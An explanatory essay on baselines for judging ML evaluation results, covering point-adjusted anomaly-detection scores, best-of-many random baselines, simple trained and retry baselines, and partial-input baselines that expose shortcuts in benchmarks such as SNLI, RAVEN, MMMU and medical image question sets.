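Time-series anomaly detection means spotting unusual stretches in a stream of readings, such as those from the pumps and valves of a water plant. A detector scores how abnormal each moment looks and flags moments that score above a threshold. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision and recall.

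In 2018 Xu and colleagues introduced *point adjustment*, a step applied before scoring anomaly detectors. If a detector flags at least one moment of an anomaly, the whole anomaly counts as detected, however long it lasts. The rationale is that one alert may be all an operator needs. Point adjustment became standard, and some papers reported only adjusted scores.

A made-up example shows how much point adjustment can raise the score of a detector that flags readings at random. The data has 100,000 readings, including five anomalies of 1,000 readings each, and the detector flags each reading with a probability of 1 in 200. It produces about 500 flags, 25 inside anomalies and 475 outside. Without point adjustment, precision is 25/500 = 0.05, recall is 25/5,000 = 0.005, and F1 is about 0.01.

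The chance that the random flags miss a particular anomaly completely is 0.995^1,000, or 0.7%, so they will usually hit all five. Point adjustment then counts all 5,000 anomalous readings as detected but leaves the false alarms at 475. Precision becomes 5,000/5,475 = 0.91, recall 1, and F1 0.95. Random flags are more likely to hit longer anomalies, and those in the common benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 readings.

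Kim, Choi and colleagues proved the general result in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) and tested it on five widely used datasets. With point adjustment, random scores beat most of the leading methods. According to the summary in *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), random scores came first on most of the datasets with the adjustment and last without it.

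Kim and colleagues also proposed a tougher baseline, an untrained neural network. Many detectors try to reconstruct their input and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. An untrained network outputs numbers close to zero for any input, so its error is roughly the size of the input. It can therefore catch a sudden jump in a sensor's value, the most common kind of anomaly in these datasets. On WADI, a dataset from a scaled-down city water network, none of the five published methods they compared beat random scores when point adjustment was used, or the untrained network when it wasn't.

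As a partial fix, they suggested PA%K, which credits a whole anomaly only if the detector flags more than K% of it. They kept a form of point adjustment because some readings inside a labelled anomaly look normal, and it seems unfair to penalise a detector for not flagging them.

Researchers have since adopted several replacement measures. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them with no-skill detectors, which were mostly random and had no information about where the anomalies were. The main test used 250 series, each with a single anomaly that typically covered about 0.3% of the readings. A measure failed on a series if a no-skill detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. Lyu also varied how many attempts the no-skill detectors had before reporting their best score.

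| Measure | Fails with 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 (credits flags near an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

VUS-ROC and VUS-PR both allow for flags that are slightly early or late. ROC measures reflect how often a detector ranks an anomalous reading above a normal one. A random detector does so half the time on average, but with only one anomaly in a series, its score varies widely by chance, and the best of 41 attempts can score very high. PR measures combine precision with recall. A random detector's precision stays close to the share of readings that are anomalous, about 0.3% here, so extra attempts improve its score little.

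Lyu therefore recommends using PR measures and reporting either a single run or the number of attempts. TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark, already recommends VUS-PR as its main measure. The six real detectors were mostly simple, long-established methods, so 90% of the best modern system's score might be harder for a random detector to reach. The one exception for PR measures was a benchmark of 52 series, where they also became vulnerable after many attempts.

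Another current approach is to build the floor into the measure. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts a random detector's expected score from the raw score, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and that expected score, as the skill score does. Researchers have long used the same correction in the adjusted Rand index, which compares ways of sorting items into clusters.

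### The best of many guesses

The number of attempts matters just as much when researchers test language models. Researchers commonly use *in-context learning*, in which the prompt contains instructions and a few worked examples. Small changes to the prompt can change the score, so they often try many prompts and report the best score. Comparing that score with the average score of a single random guesser favors the model, because the model had many attempts and the guesser had one.

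Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose the *maximum random baseline* instead. It is the score one would expect from the best of several random classifiers, with as many classifiers as there were prompts. For *t* independent guessers on *n* questions, the expected best accuracy is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − F(k)^t], summed over k = 0, 1, …, n − 1

where F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets *k* or fewer questions right. All *t* guessers do that badly with probability F(k)^t, so each term is the probability that at least one of them does better.

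On 100 questions with two equally likely answers, a random guesser averages 50%. The best of 10 guessers averages about 58%, and the best of 100 about 62.5%. A researcher who tries 100 prompts and gets 60% from the best one might report a skill of (60 − 50) / 50 = 0.2. Measured against the maximum random baseline of 62.5%, the skill is slightly negative. Luck matters less on larger tests. With 1,000 questions, the best of 100 guessers averages only about 54%.

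Yauney and Mimno recommend applying this baseline to the *validation set*, the questions used to choose the prompt. If the best prompt cannot beat the baseline there, the researcher should not use the held-out test questions yet, to avoid overusing them. When the researcher runs the chosen prompt once on fresh questions, the ordinary floor is the right one again.

Neither kind of random baseline replaces the constant-answer baseline. If "yes" is correct for 70 of 100 questions, always answering "yes" scores 70%, which is higher than the expected best score among 100 coin-flippers. The sensible floor is the higher of the random and constant-answer baselines.

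### Simple trained baselines

All the baselines so far ignore the input or barely use it. A *simple trained baseline* learns from the training data with a standard method that needs little compute, such as fitting a straight line or a set of decision trees. It is much harder to beat, and scoring below it means something different from scoring below the earlier baselines.

A system that is supposed to have a capacity should at least beat a null agent or a random agent. A trained baseline may have some of that capacity itself. A decision-tree model that accurately predicts how easily a chemical dissolves has learned something real about solubility, so it cannot serve as an agent that lacks the capacity by construction. If it matches a large neural network, the task did not need the large network, though the network may still predict solubility well.

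Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, looked at how often this happens in leading science journals. They took 36 prediction tasks across eight scientific fields from papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. Each paper had presented a new deep-learning method.

For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote and ran one program to make the predictions. The program could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and had no access to pretrained models, the wider internet, or the test answers. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median of the attempts that produced a score.

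They report *simple baseline strength*:

SBS = (M_baseline − M_trivial) / (M_published − M_trivial)

M is the score on whatever measure the original paper used. The trivial predictor is a constant or a fixed rule, such as always predicting the average value or the most common class. SBS has the same form as a skill score, but its upper end is the published model's score instead of a perfect score.

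The median SBS across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks the automatic baseline matched or beat the published model. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but does not change the median.

The new methods may still be useful even with a median SBS of 95.5%. Suppose the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the baseline 0.69 and the published model 0.70, which gives an SBS of 95%. If a slightly cleverer fixed rule scored 0.65 and became the trivial predictor, SBS would fall to 80%, although neither model had changed. Ellington and colleagues also warn that SBS depends on the choice of trivial predictor, and add that equal steps in SBS may not be equally useful. In some applications the last hundredth could matter a great deal.

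The baselines were also not always simple. The prompt specified a "reasonable" baseline, and 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Another 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The study shows that a competent programmer, in this case an AI model, can recover most of the reported gain on a typical task with half an hour of computing.

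The baseline may have benefited because the task instructions often stated the published score, and because Claude might have seen some of the papers or datasets in training. A further experiment on nine tasks makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the baseline's performance. When Claude had each task's training data and the full text of the paper, median SBS was 0.88. Removing the text made little difference, but removing the training data cut the median to 0.17.

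Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the result. The comparison uses the score printed in each paper, without rerunning the published model under the same conditions, and the reconstructed tasks may not match the originals exactly. The sample includes only open-access papers with public data and covers no generative modelling, so the 12 out of 36 is not an estimate for science as a whole. The six tasks with an SBS below 0.5 all gave the program raw sequences, chemical structure strings or atomic coordinates, though simple baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input.

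Human researchers had already found the same pattern in single fields. In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders studied models that predict how a cell responds when someone alters the activity of particular genes. According to Ellington and colleagues, none of the five foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) or two other deep-learning models in the study did better than the simple baselines. In the title of their *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders write that deep learning "does not yet outperform simple linear baselines", and the "yet" is a fair qualification. One-layer linear models also beat the Transformer models they were tested against on nine datasets for long-range time-series forecasting.

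### Retrying as a baseline for agents

The obvious simple baseline for an AI agent built around a language model is the same model with less scaffolding. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tests this on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The version it uses includes example tests for every problem, so an agent can check its program before submitting it.

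Three well-known agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, respond to a failed test in elaborate ways. They debug the program, explore alternative solutions, or write a reflection on what went wrong before trying again. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three baselines that do none of this:

- *Retry* runs the same model again, up to five times, until a program passes the example tests.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
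- *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

Over five runs of each agent, the best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The papers that introduced the three agents had not tested any of these baselines, so the agents' high scores were not evidence that reflection or debugging was responsible. The gain could have come just from having several attempts and a way to tell which one worked.

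Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, went from solving almost no competition problems to solving over 15% with a thousand attempts per problem and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agent evaluations must control for cost even when the money doesn't matter, because developers can otherwise raise accuracy just by retrying.

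Retrying GPT-4 is a very different baseline from submitting an empty file, because GPT-4 can write programs. A tie with the retry baseline therefore undermines the claim that the agent's extra machinery helps, but not the claim that the agent can program. The machinery might still help on harder work, such as repairing real software, where there may not be a ready-made test to pick out the right attempt.

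## Solvers that see only part of the question

A partial-input baseline withholds a part of each question that a genuine solution needs, so its solver can be as strong as GPT-4. For example, a model that answers questions about X-rays without receiving the images can't be reading them, even if it knows a lot of medicine.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure for a trained model:

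1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

With a large language model, researchers often skip training and leave part of the question out of the prompt. This is quicker, but it reveals only shortcuts the model can already use.

The result needs two comparisons. Comparing it with chance, or with the best constant answer, shows whether the remaining part gives anything away. Comparing it with the score of a model that sees everything shows how much of that model's success the leak could account for. The formula has the same form as simple baseline strength:

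share = (S_partial − S_floor) / (S_full − S_floor)

### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

In natural language inference, a solver reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (*entailment*), makes it false (*contradiction*) or leaves it open (*neutral*). The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

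In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each one. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. The best full-input model they tested scored 86.5%, so the classifier achieved nearly two thirds of that model's lead over the constant answer without using the premises ((67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3) = 0.63).

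To contradict a caption, the workers often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For a neutral sentence, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made it longer, and half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field mentioned animals outdoors. A person checking the sentences one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each is a good example by itself.

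In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). It beat the constant answer on six of them and gave the constant answer every time on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result with the premises included (80.6%).

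One of those four, DPR, shows why the withheld part must be necessary for answering the question. DPR tests whether a solver can tell what a pronoun refers to. The premise might say that people raise dogs because "they" are obedient, and the hypothesis repeats the sentence with "dogs" or "people" in place of "they", so removing the premise removes almost no information. The 2018 network scored 49.95%, the same as the constant answer, but a current language model would probably do much better, because it could use the fact that people value obedience in dogs. DPR is meant to test that kind of reasoning, so a high hypothesis-only score would not be evidence of a shortcut.

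### RAVEN's answer options

RAVEN, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, contains 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The figures change along each row according to rules. The solver must infer them and pick the missing figure from eight options, so guessing scores 12.5%.

The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong option by copying the right answer and changing one attribute. Here is a made-up set of such options, without its grid.

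| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | medium | grey |
| 2 | pentagon | medium | black |
| 3 | pentagon | small | grey |
| 4 | pentagon | medium | grey |
| 5 | circle | medium | grey |
| 6 | pentagon | large | grey |
| 7 | pentagon | medium | white |
| 8 | pentagon | tiny | grey |

Six of the eight options are pentagons, five are medium and six are grey. Only option 4 is a medium grey pentagon, so a solver can identify it as the answer by counting shapes, sizes and colours, without knowing the rules.

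Neural networks learned this shortcut too. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the options alone. A standard image network got about 72% right. CoPINet, which is built to contrast the options with one another, got about 94%. It scored 91% with the whole puzzle, and people score about 84%.

Hu and colleagues also repaired the options. Their generator starts with the right answer, say a medium grey pentagon, and changes one attribute, such as shape, to make a second option, an otherwise identical square. It then picks another attribute, such as size, and makes a large copy of each, which gives four options. Repeating this with black as the alternative to grey gives eight. Each shape, size and colour now appears in four options. Every option relates to the other seven in the same way, so counting attribute values no longer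 helps.

On the repaired version, I-RAVEN, networks that saw only the options scored between 12% and 15%. CoPINet's score with the whole puzzle fell from about 91% to about 46%, which is still well above chance. The repair also makes guessing easier for a solver that works out only the shape rule. Such a solver can now eliminate four options and guess among the other four, for a score of 25%. In the original set above, it can eliminate only two and would score about 17%. Middling scores on I-RAVEN may therefore come from solving part of each puzzle.

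### Choosing an answer to an unseen question

The classifiers that exploited SNLI and RAVEN had thousands of training examples. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested whether language models could do something similar with 5 to 25 examples in the prompt. They gave four open models the answer choices from three multiple-choice benchmarks, without the questions. The models significantly beat the constant answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 70B got the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the constant answer scores about 25%. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the ending that best continues a passage. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone may be enough to identify the right ending.

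Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the models had memorised the tests. To check, the researchers showed them each question with four blank choices, or with the right answer repeated four times, and asked for the letter. A model could identify the letter only if it had memorised it. Only one of these prompts ever beat the constant-answer baseline, and then just barely.

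A model could also judge each choice on its own, for instance by giving a lower score to any choice that contains "not". But on two of the benchmarks, the models did worse when they judged each choice separately than when they saw all four, so they were probably comparing the choices. For example, if three choices are odd numbers and one is even, a model could pick the even one because it differs from the rest.

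The third explanation, that a model might infer the question from the choices, is the most problematic for the baseline. Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question to fit the choices and then answer it, which worked about as well as picking from the choices directly. They examined 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 had reached the right answer on ARC, a set of school science questions. In 43 of them, one of the choices answered the invented question, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original.

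Reconstructing a missing question takes some reasoning, so a choices-only score shows that a solver can get points without reading the question, but not that it did so without reasoning. Balepur and colleagues add that reconstruction accounts for only part of the choices-only scores, and they recommend reporting these scores instead of the weaker constant-answer baseline.

### Image questions without the image

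MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions with images, drawn from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU without the images. It answered 52.3% correctly, even with refusals counted as wrong. With images, GPT-4o's published score on the validation set is 69.1%, and always choosing the most common option gets 26.8%. GPT-4o therefore keeps about 60% of its lead over that baseline when the images are removed, though the two GPT-4o scores come from different versions of the model and slightly different sets of questions.

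One MMMU question asks the solver to label a figure showing the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. Each option lists the stages in a different order, and anyone who has studied the subject knows the usual order without looking at the figure. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a text-only model, Llama-3-70B, noted that it couldn't see the image and then gave the right answer. The model could still use its knowledge of biology, so its success weakens the claim that the question tests the use of images but doesn't affect the claim that it tests biological knowledge.

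Brown and colleagues tested whether models that answer without seeing the images or videos rely on prior knowledge or on patterns in the benchmark. They split each benchmark's questions into five groups, trained a text-only model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On CV-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 60.3. In its questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases. On MMMU, the score barely changed (34.2 before training, 33.6 after), so success there without images comes mostly from prior knowledge.

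The two leaks need different repairs: balancing the answers in VSI-Bench and removing questions from MMMU. Yue and colleagues had four text-only models try every MMMU question ten times, and removed a question if at least three of the models answered it correctly more than half the time. They then raised the number of options from four to ten, and human reviewers dropped more questions whose images were irrelevant. The resulting benchmark, MMMU-Pro, has 1,730 questions.

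GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. Some of that drop is expected because random guesses are right less often when there are more options. If GPT-4o could answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, its four-option score and the chance score of 24.9% imply *k* = 0.53. In the ten-option version, chance is 12.8% rather than 10% because some questions have fewer than ten options. The same *k* would then give 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128 = 59%, which is 5 points above the actual score. GPT-4o may have been ruling out implausible options in the four-option version rather than guessing at random, or the new options may be harder to tell from the right one.

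The fairest test of the repair uses models that played no part in the filtering. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests two such models on MMMU's health questions and on the 286 health questions in MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Questions | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMMU | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMMU-Pro | 21.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | MMMU | 41.0% | 47.1% |
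| GPT-5.4-nano | MMMU-Pro | 19.2% | 22.7% |

Without images, both models scored far lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, but still above the roughly 13% expected from guessing. Adding the image raised Qwen's score by 25 points on the repaired questions and 15 on the originals. GPT-5.4-nano gained slightly less from the image on the repaired questions than on the originals.

Scores on text-only tests also depend on whether a model detects that something is missing and how it responds. *MIRAGE* (2026) measures how often models answer questions about an image that isn't attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. Counting refusals as wrong lowers the score of a model that declines to answer because the image is missing.

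### What a score below chance means

Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 medical image questions from six datasets, withholding different parts of the questions. They also built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions from three of those datasets, after removing or rewriting questions with shortcuts.

| What the models received | Six original datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
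| Question, options and image | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | about 22% | 20% to 26% |

On the original datasets, the share available without the image is (53.96 − 22) / (62.63 − 22), or nearly four fifths. Wang and colleagues' per-model scores average about ten points lower with the image and about seven points lower without it, but give almost the same share.

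Text-only accuracy fell from 54% to 5% after the repair, which is lower than a successful repair should produce. A model that lacks the information it needs should score about the same as random guessing, which here is at least 20%. To score 5%, it has to pick wrong answers systematically, which could happen in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation for a text-only score below chance is question selection. Suppose a text-only model guesses at random on 1,000 questions with five options each and gets about 200 right. If the benchmark's makers delete those 200, the model's recorded answers score zero on the remaining 800, even though those questions are unchanged and some may not need the image. A second model guessing at random would still get about 20%. Wang and colleagues kept 22.6% of the 4,432 candidate questions, and their selection included "difficulty and visual-dependence scoring".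 If that scoring used the models in the table, or similar ones, a text-only score far below chance partly reflects how they chose the questions.

The text could also be misleading. A patient's history might suggest a common disease when the scan shows a rare one, and a model that sees only the history would confidently choose the common disease. Such questions need the image and make good test items. The models did slightly better with only the image and options than with the question text added, which fits this explanation. But when a language model examined 300 wrong answers from three models given the image, question text and options, it judged that the question text had contributed to the error in only 32.

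Finally, some models may have declined to answer without an image, and the scoring counted replies with no readable answer as wrong. Such replies made up about 2% of all replies in the main audit, so they explain little unless they were much more common on these questions.

Selection probably accounts for much of the fall, because the score with everything included also fell, from 63% to 27%, barely better than guessing. A set of questions that models fail will also include faulty ones, since nobody can reliably answer a question with a wrong answer key. Medical experts reviewed a separate sample of 70 errors while developing MedQA-MM, and the largest category, with 29 cases, was problems with the question or the data.

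A score this far below chance is also a shortcut in its own right. If the option that looks best from the text is right only 5.21% of the time, a solver can cross it out and guess among the others. With five options this gives

(1 − 0.0521) / 4 = 23.7%

without looking at any image, which is close to the 26.59% that the models scored with everything. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of this in 2018. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction.

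Wang and colleagues call their set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free, and they warn against reading too much into any single setting. Testing text-only models that had no role in choosing the questions would help separate the explanations. If their scores rise towards 20%, the 5% came mostly from selection, but if they stay near 5%, the text does point to the wrong answer.

### Usable information

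Accuracy records only whether the top choice was right. A finer measure, *V-usable information*, asks how much better a family of models can predict the answer with an input than with a blank one. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses it to compare datasets. It is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | blank) − H_V(Y | X)

where X is the input, Y the right answer and V the family of models, such as all the versions of one network that different training could produce. H_V is the lowest average of −log₂ *p* that any model in the family can reach, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

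Take three equally common labels, as in SNLI. With a blank input the best a model can do is give each label a probability of 1/3, so H_V = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Suppose that the best hypothesis-only model always gives the right label a probability of 0.6, and the best full-input model 0.9. Then:

- the hypothesis alone provides 1.58 − 0.74 = 0.85 bits (before rounding)
- the hypothesis and premise together provide 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43 bits
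- the premise adds the difference, 0.58 bits.

A benchmark meant to test reasoning from premises should have most of its usable information in that last figure.

The family V matters because a model may be unable to use information that is present. An encrypted answer key contains every answer, but it provides no usable information to a model that can't decrypt it. Similarly, the DPR hypotheses held no usable information for the 2018 network but might hold a lot for a 2026 model. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* found more usable information in SNLI than in its successor, MultiNLI, for the widely used language model BERT, which makes SNLI easier for BERT. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 words held most of the information that BERT could use.

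There is also a version for single questions, *pointwise V-information*:

PVI = log₂ (probability of the right answer given the input) − log₂ (its probability given a blank)

The value for a single question is negative when the input makes the right answer look less likely, as with the misleading patient history. The average over a whole dataset cannot be negative, because the model family includes models that ignore the input, and these do as well as models given a blank input. A text-only model trained on questions like those in MedQA-MM would therefore learn to ignore the misleading text or rule out the tempting option. The 5% result came from models without this training.

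### Shortcuts that the baseline misses

A partial-input baseline that scores at chance is weak evidence that a benchmark has no shortcuts. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset. They add one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label.

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
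|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the premise's code alone, or the hypothesis's alone, gives a solver no information about the label. In a dataset consisting of just these nine combinations, any baseline that sees only one of the sentences scores at chance, while a solver that sees both and has memorised the table scores 100% without understanding either.

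Datasets like that don't arise by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a milder case in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples it had been missing. For example, it learned to call "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the extra word was "camera", because captions about cameras usually describe people smiling. The word "camera" does not contradict crying, even if the association could count as knowledge of the world, and a solver that relies on it would be wrong about a boy who cries in front of a camera.

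The researchers found the camera shortcut because they withheld slightly less of the question than usual. Detecting shortcuts that compare whole sentences, such as counting the words they share, requires a baseline that sees both sentences.

### When a model could ignore the context

Gururangan and colleagues also used their hypothesis-only classifier to evaluate full-input models. They split SNLI's test set into "easy" examples, which the classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full-input model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on giveaway words.

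That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that always gave the same answers as the classifier would score 0% on them. A model that scores 72.7% must also be using other information, most likely the premise. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to giveaway words.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had solved, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. A model that ignores premises would give the same answer for both premises. One hypothesis said that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking an ox in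 a green field, so the right label was contradiction. In the new premise she sits on the ox as it crosses the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment.

They made 300 such edits to SNLI, 50 for each possible change of label, and tested RoBERTa on them, a language model they had trained on ordinary SNLI with premises and hypotheses. Its average accuracy was 73%. It was right 90% of the time when a contradiction became an entailment, and between 76% and 78% of the time on four of the other five changes. It scored about 75% on another 300 edited examples from a related task. The model clearly used the premise, although its training data would have let it get most answers right without one.

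The "they don't" in the title is still too strong. When a neutral example became an entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger are more careful in their conclusion, where they call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

Researchers can also run this kind of test in reverse by changing the suspected cue and keeping the right answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with AI judges that must find the step where an agent went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of the agent's work but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer comes from moving the cue.

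Wang and colleagues took 306 medical questions in which the right option was the longest and had a language model lengthen one or two wrong options without changing their meaning. They then gave both versions to 17 model configurations. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on average. The models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong ones 2.9 points less often, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder overall. The models had the image, the history and the options, but length still affected some answers. The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

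## Solvers that match pixels or words

A surface-similarity solver takes the whole question as input but measures only how much its parts overlap, so it can detect some shortcuts that a partial-input baseline misses. It might pick the answer option that shares the most pixels with a picture in the question, or label one sentence as following from another because the same words appear in both.

### Copying the input grid

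In a made-up puzzle in the style of Chollet's grid tasks, the rule is to fill the inside of a blue outline with yellow on a 10 × 10 grid. The outline encloses six cells, so the other 94 stay the same. A program that copies the input gets 94% of the cells right without looking for a rule.

If the score is the share of correct cells, copying the input grid gets 94% on this puzzle, so a solver that gets 97% has covered only half the distance from that baseline to a perfect score. A solver that fills in all six cells correctly but gets seven others wrong scores 93%, which ranks it below the copy. If only an exact match counts, as on ARC, the copy scores zero. The copy would also score zero if only the six cells that change were scored, but a program that painted the whole grid yellow would then score 100%.

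*Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic* (Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2023) describes a solver that uses a neural network to compress each grid into a list of numbers. The solver subtracts the numbers for an example input from those for its output, adds the difference to the numbers for a new input, and turns the result back into a grid. On ARC's 400 evaluation tasks, it coloured up to 71% of cells correctly but solved only 8 tasks (2%) exactly, with three attempts at each.

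Black cells account for much of the gap, because black is the usual background colour. When Thoms and colleagues left out the black cells, accuracy fell to about 33%. They also found that cell accuracy was higher on tasks whose example inputs and outputs were more alike. Copying the input would also score higher on those tasks, so it is the baseline to compare with the 71%. The next section covers a similar problem with scores for 3D shapes that count shared volume.

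### Solving Raven's matrices with pixels

The RAVEN puzzles are modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Its problems also show a grid of figures, or a single pattern, with one piece missing. Most early programs for solving them worked from descriptions of the figures, such as "large triangle inside circle". *A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Kunda, McGreggor and Goel, 2013) describes a program that works directly on the images.

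Suppose the top row shows a triangle pointing up, then the same triangle pointing right. The bottom row shows an arrow pointing up, then a blank. The program, which never identifies the shapes, tries rotations, reflections and ways of combining images. It keeps the one that makes the first triangle match the second most closely, pixel by pixel, which here is a rotation. It then applies that rotation to the arrow and picks the answer option most like the result.

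*Not quite any way you slice it* (Yang, McGreggor and Kunda, 2020) reports that an expanded version solved 57 of the 60 problems on the Standard Progressive Matrices. Guessing would solve eight or nine. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that a program by Lovett and colleagues, which compares objects and the relations between them, solved 56.

The pixel program can only transform and compare images, but people may solve some of the test's problems in a similar way. Its method is therefore not clearly a shortcut, even though the test is supposed to measure general intelligence. Kunda and her colleagues point to evidence that people can use mental imagery on the test as well as verbal reasoning. Their earlier paper, *Taking a Look (Literally!) at the Raven's Intelligence Test*, adds that brain imaging suggests autistic people may rely more on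 visual regions when they take the test.

The pixel program also does more than match pixels, because it infers how one figure changes into another and applies that change to a new figure, which is roughly what solving the puzzles requires. It uses pixel overlap only to choose the change that fits best. So it cannot serve as a baseline that lacks the capacity being tested by construction, unless that capacity is defined more narrowly, for example as reasoning in words.

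However, its designers did some of the reasoning by choosing transformations with this kind of puzzle in mind, much as people wrote the grid operations for the brute-force solvers on ARC. Yang and colleagues also varied how the program combined its comparisons, and the score ranged from 13 to 57 depending on that choice alone. The 57 is the best score from those settings on the same 60 problems, so it probably overstates how well the program would do on new ones.

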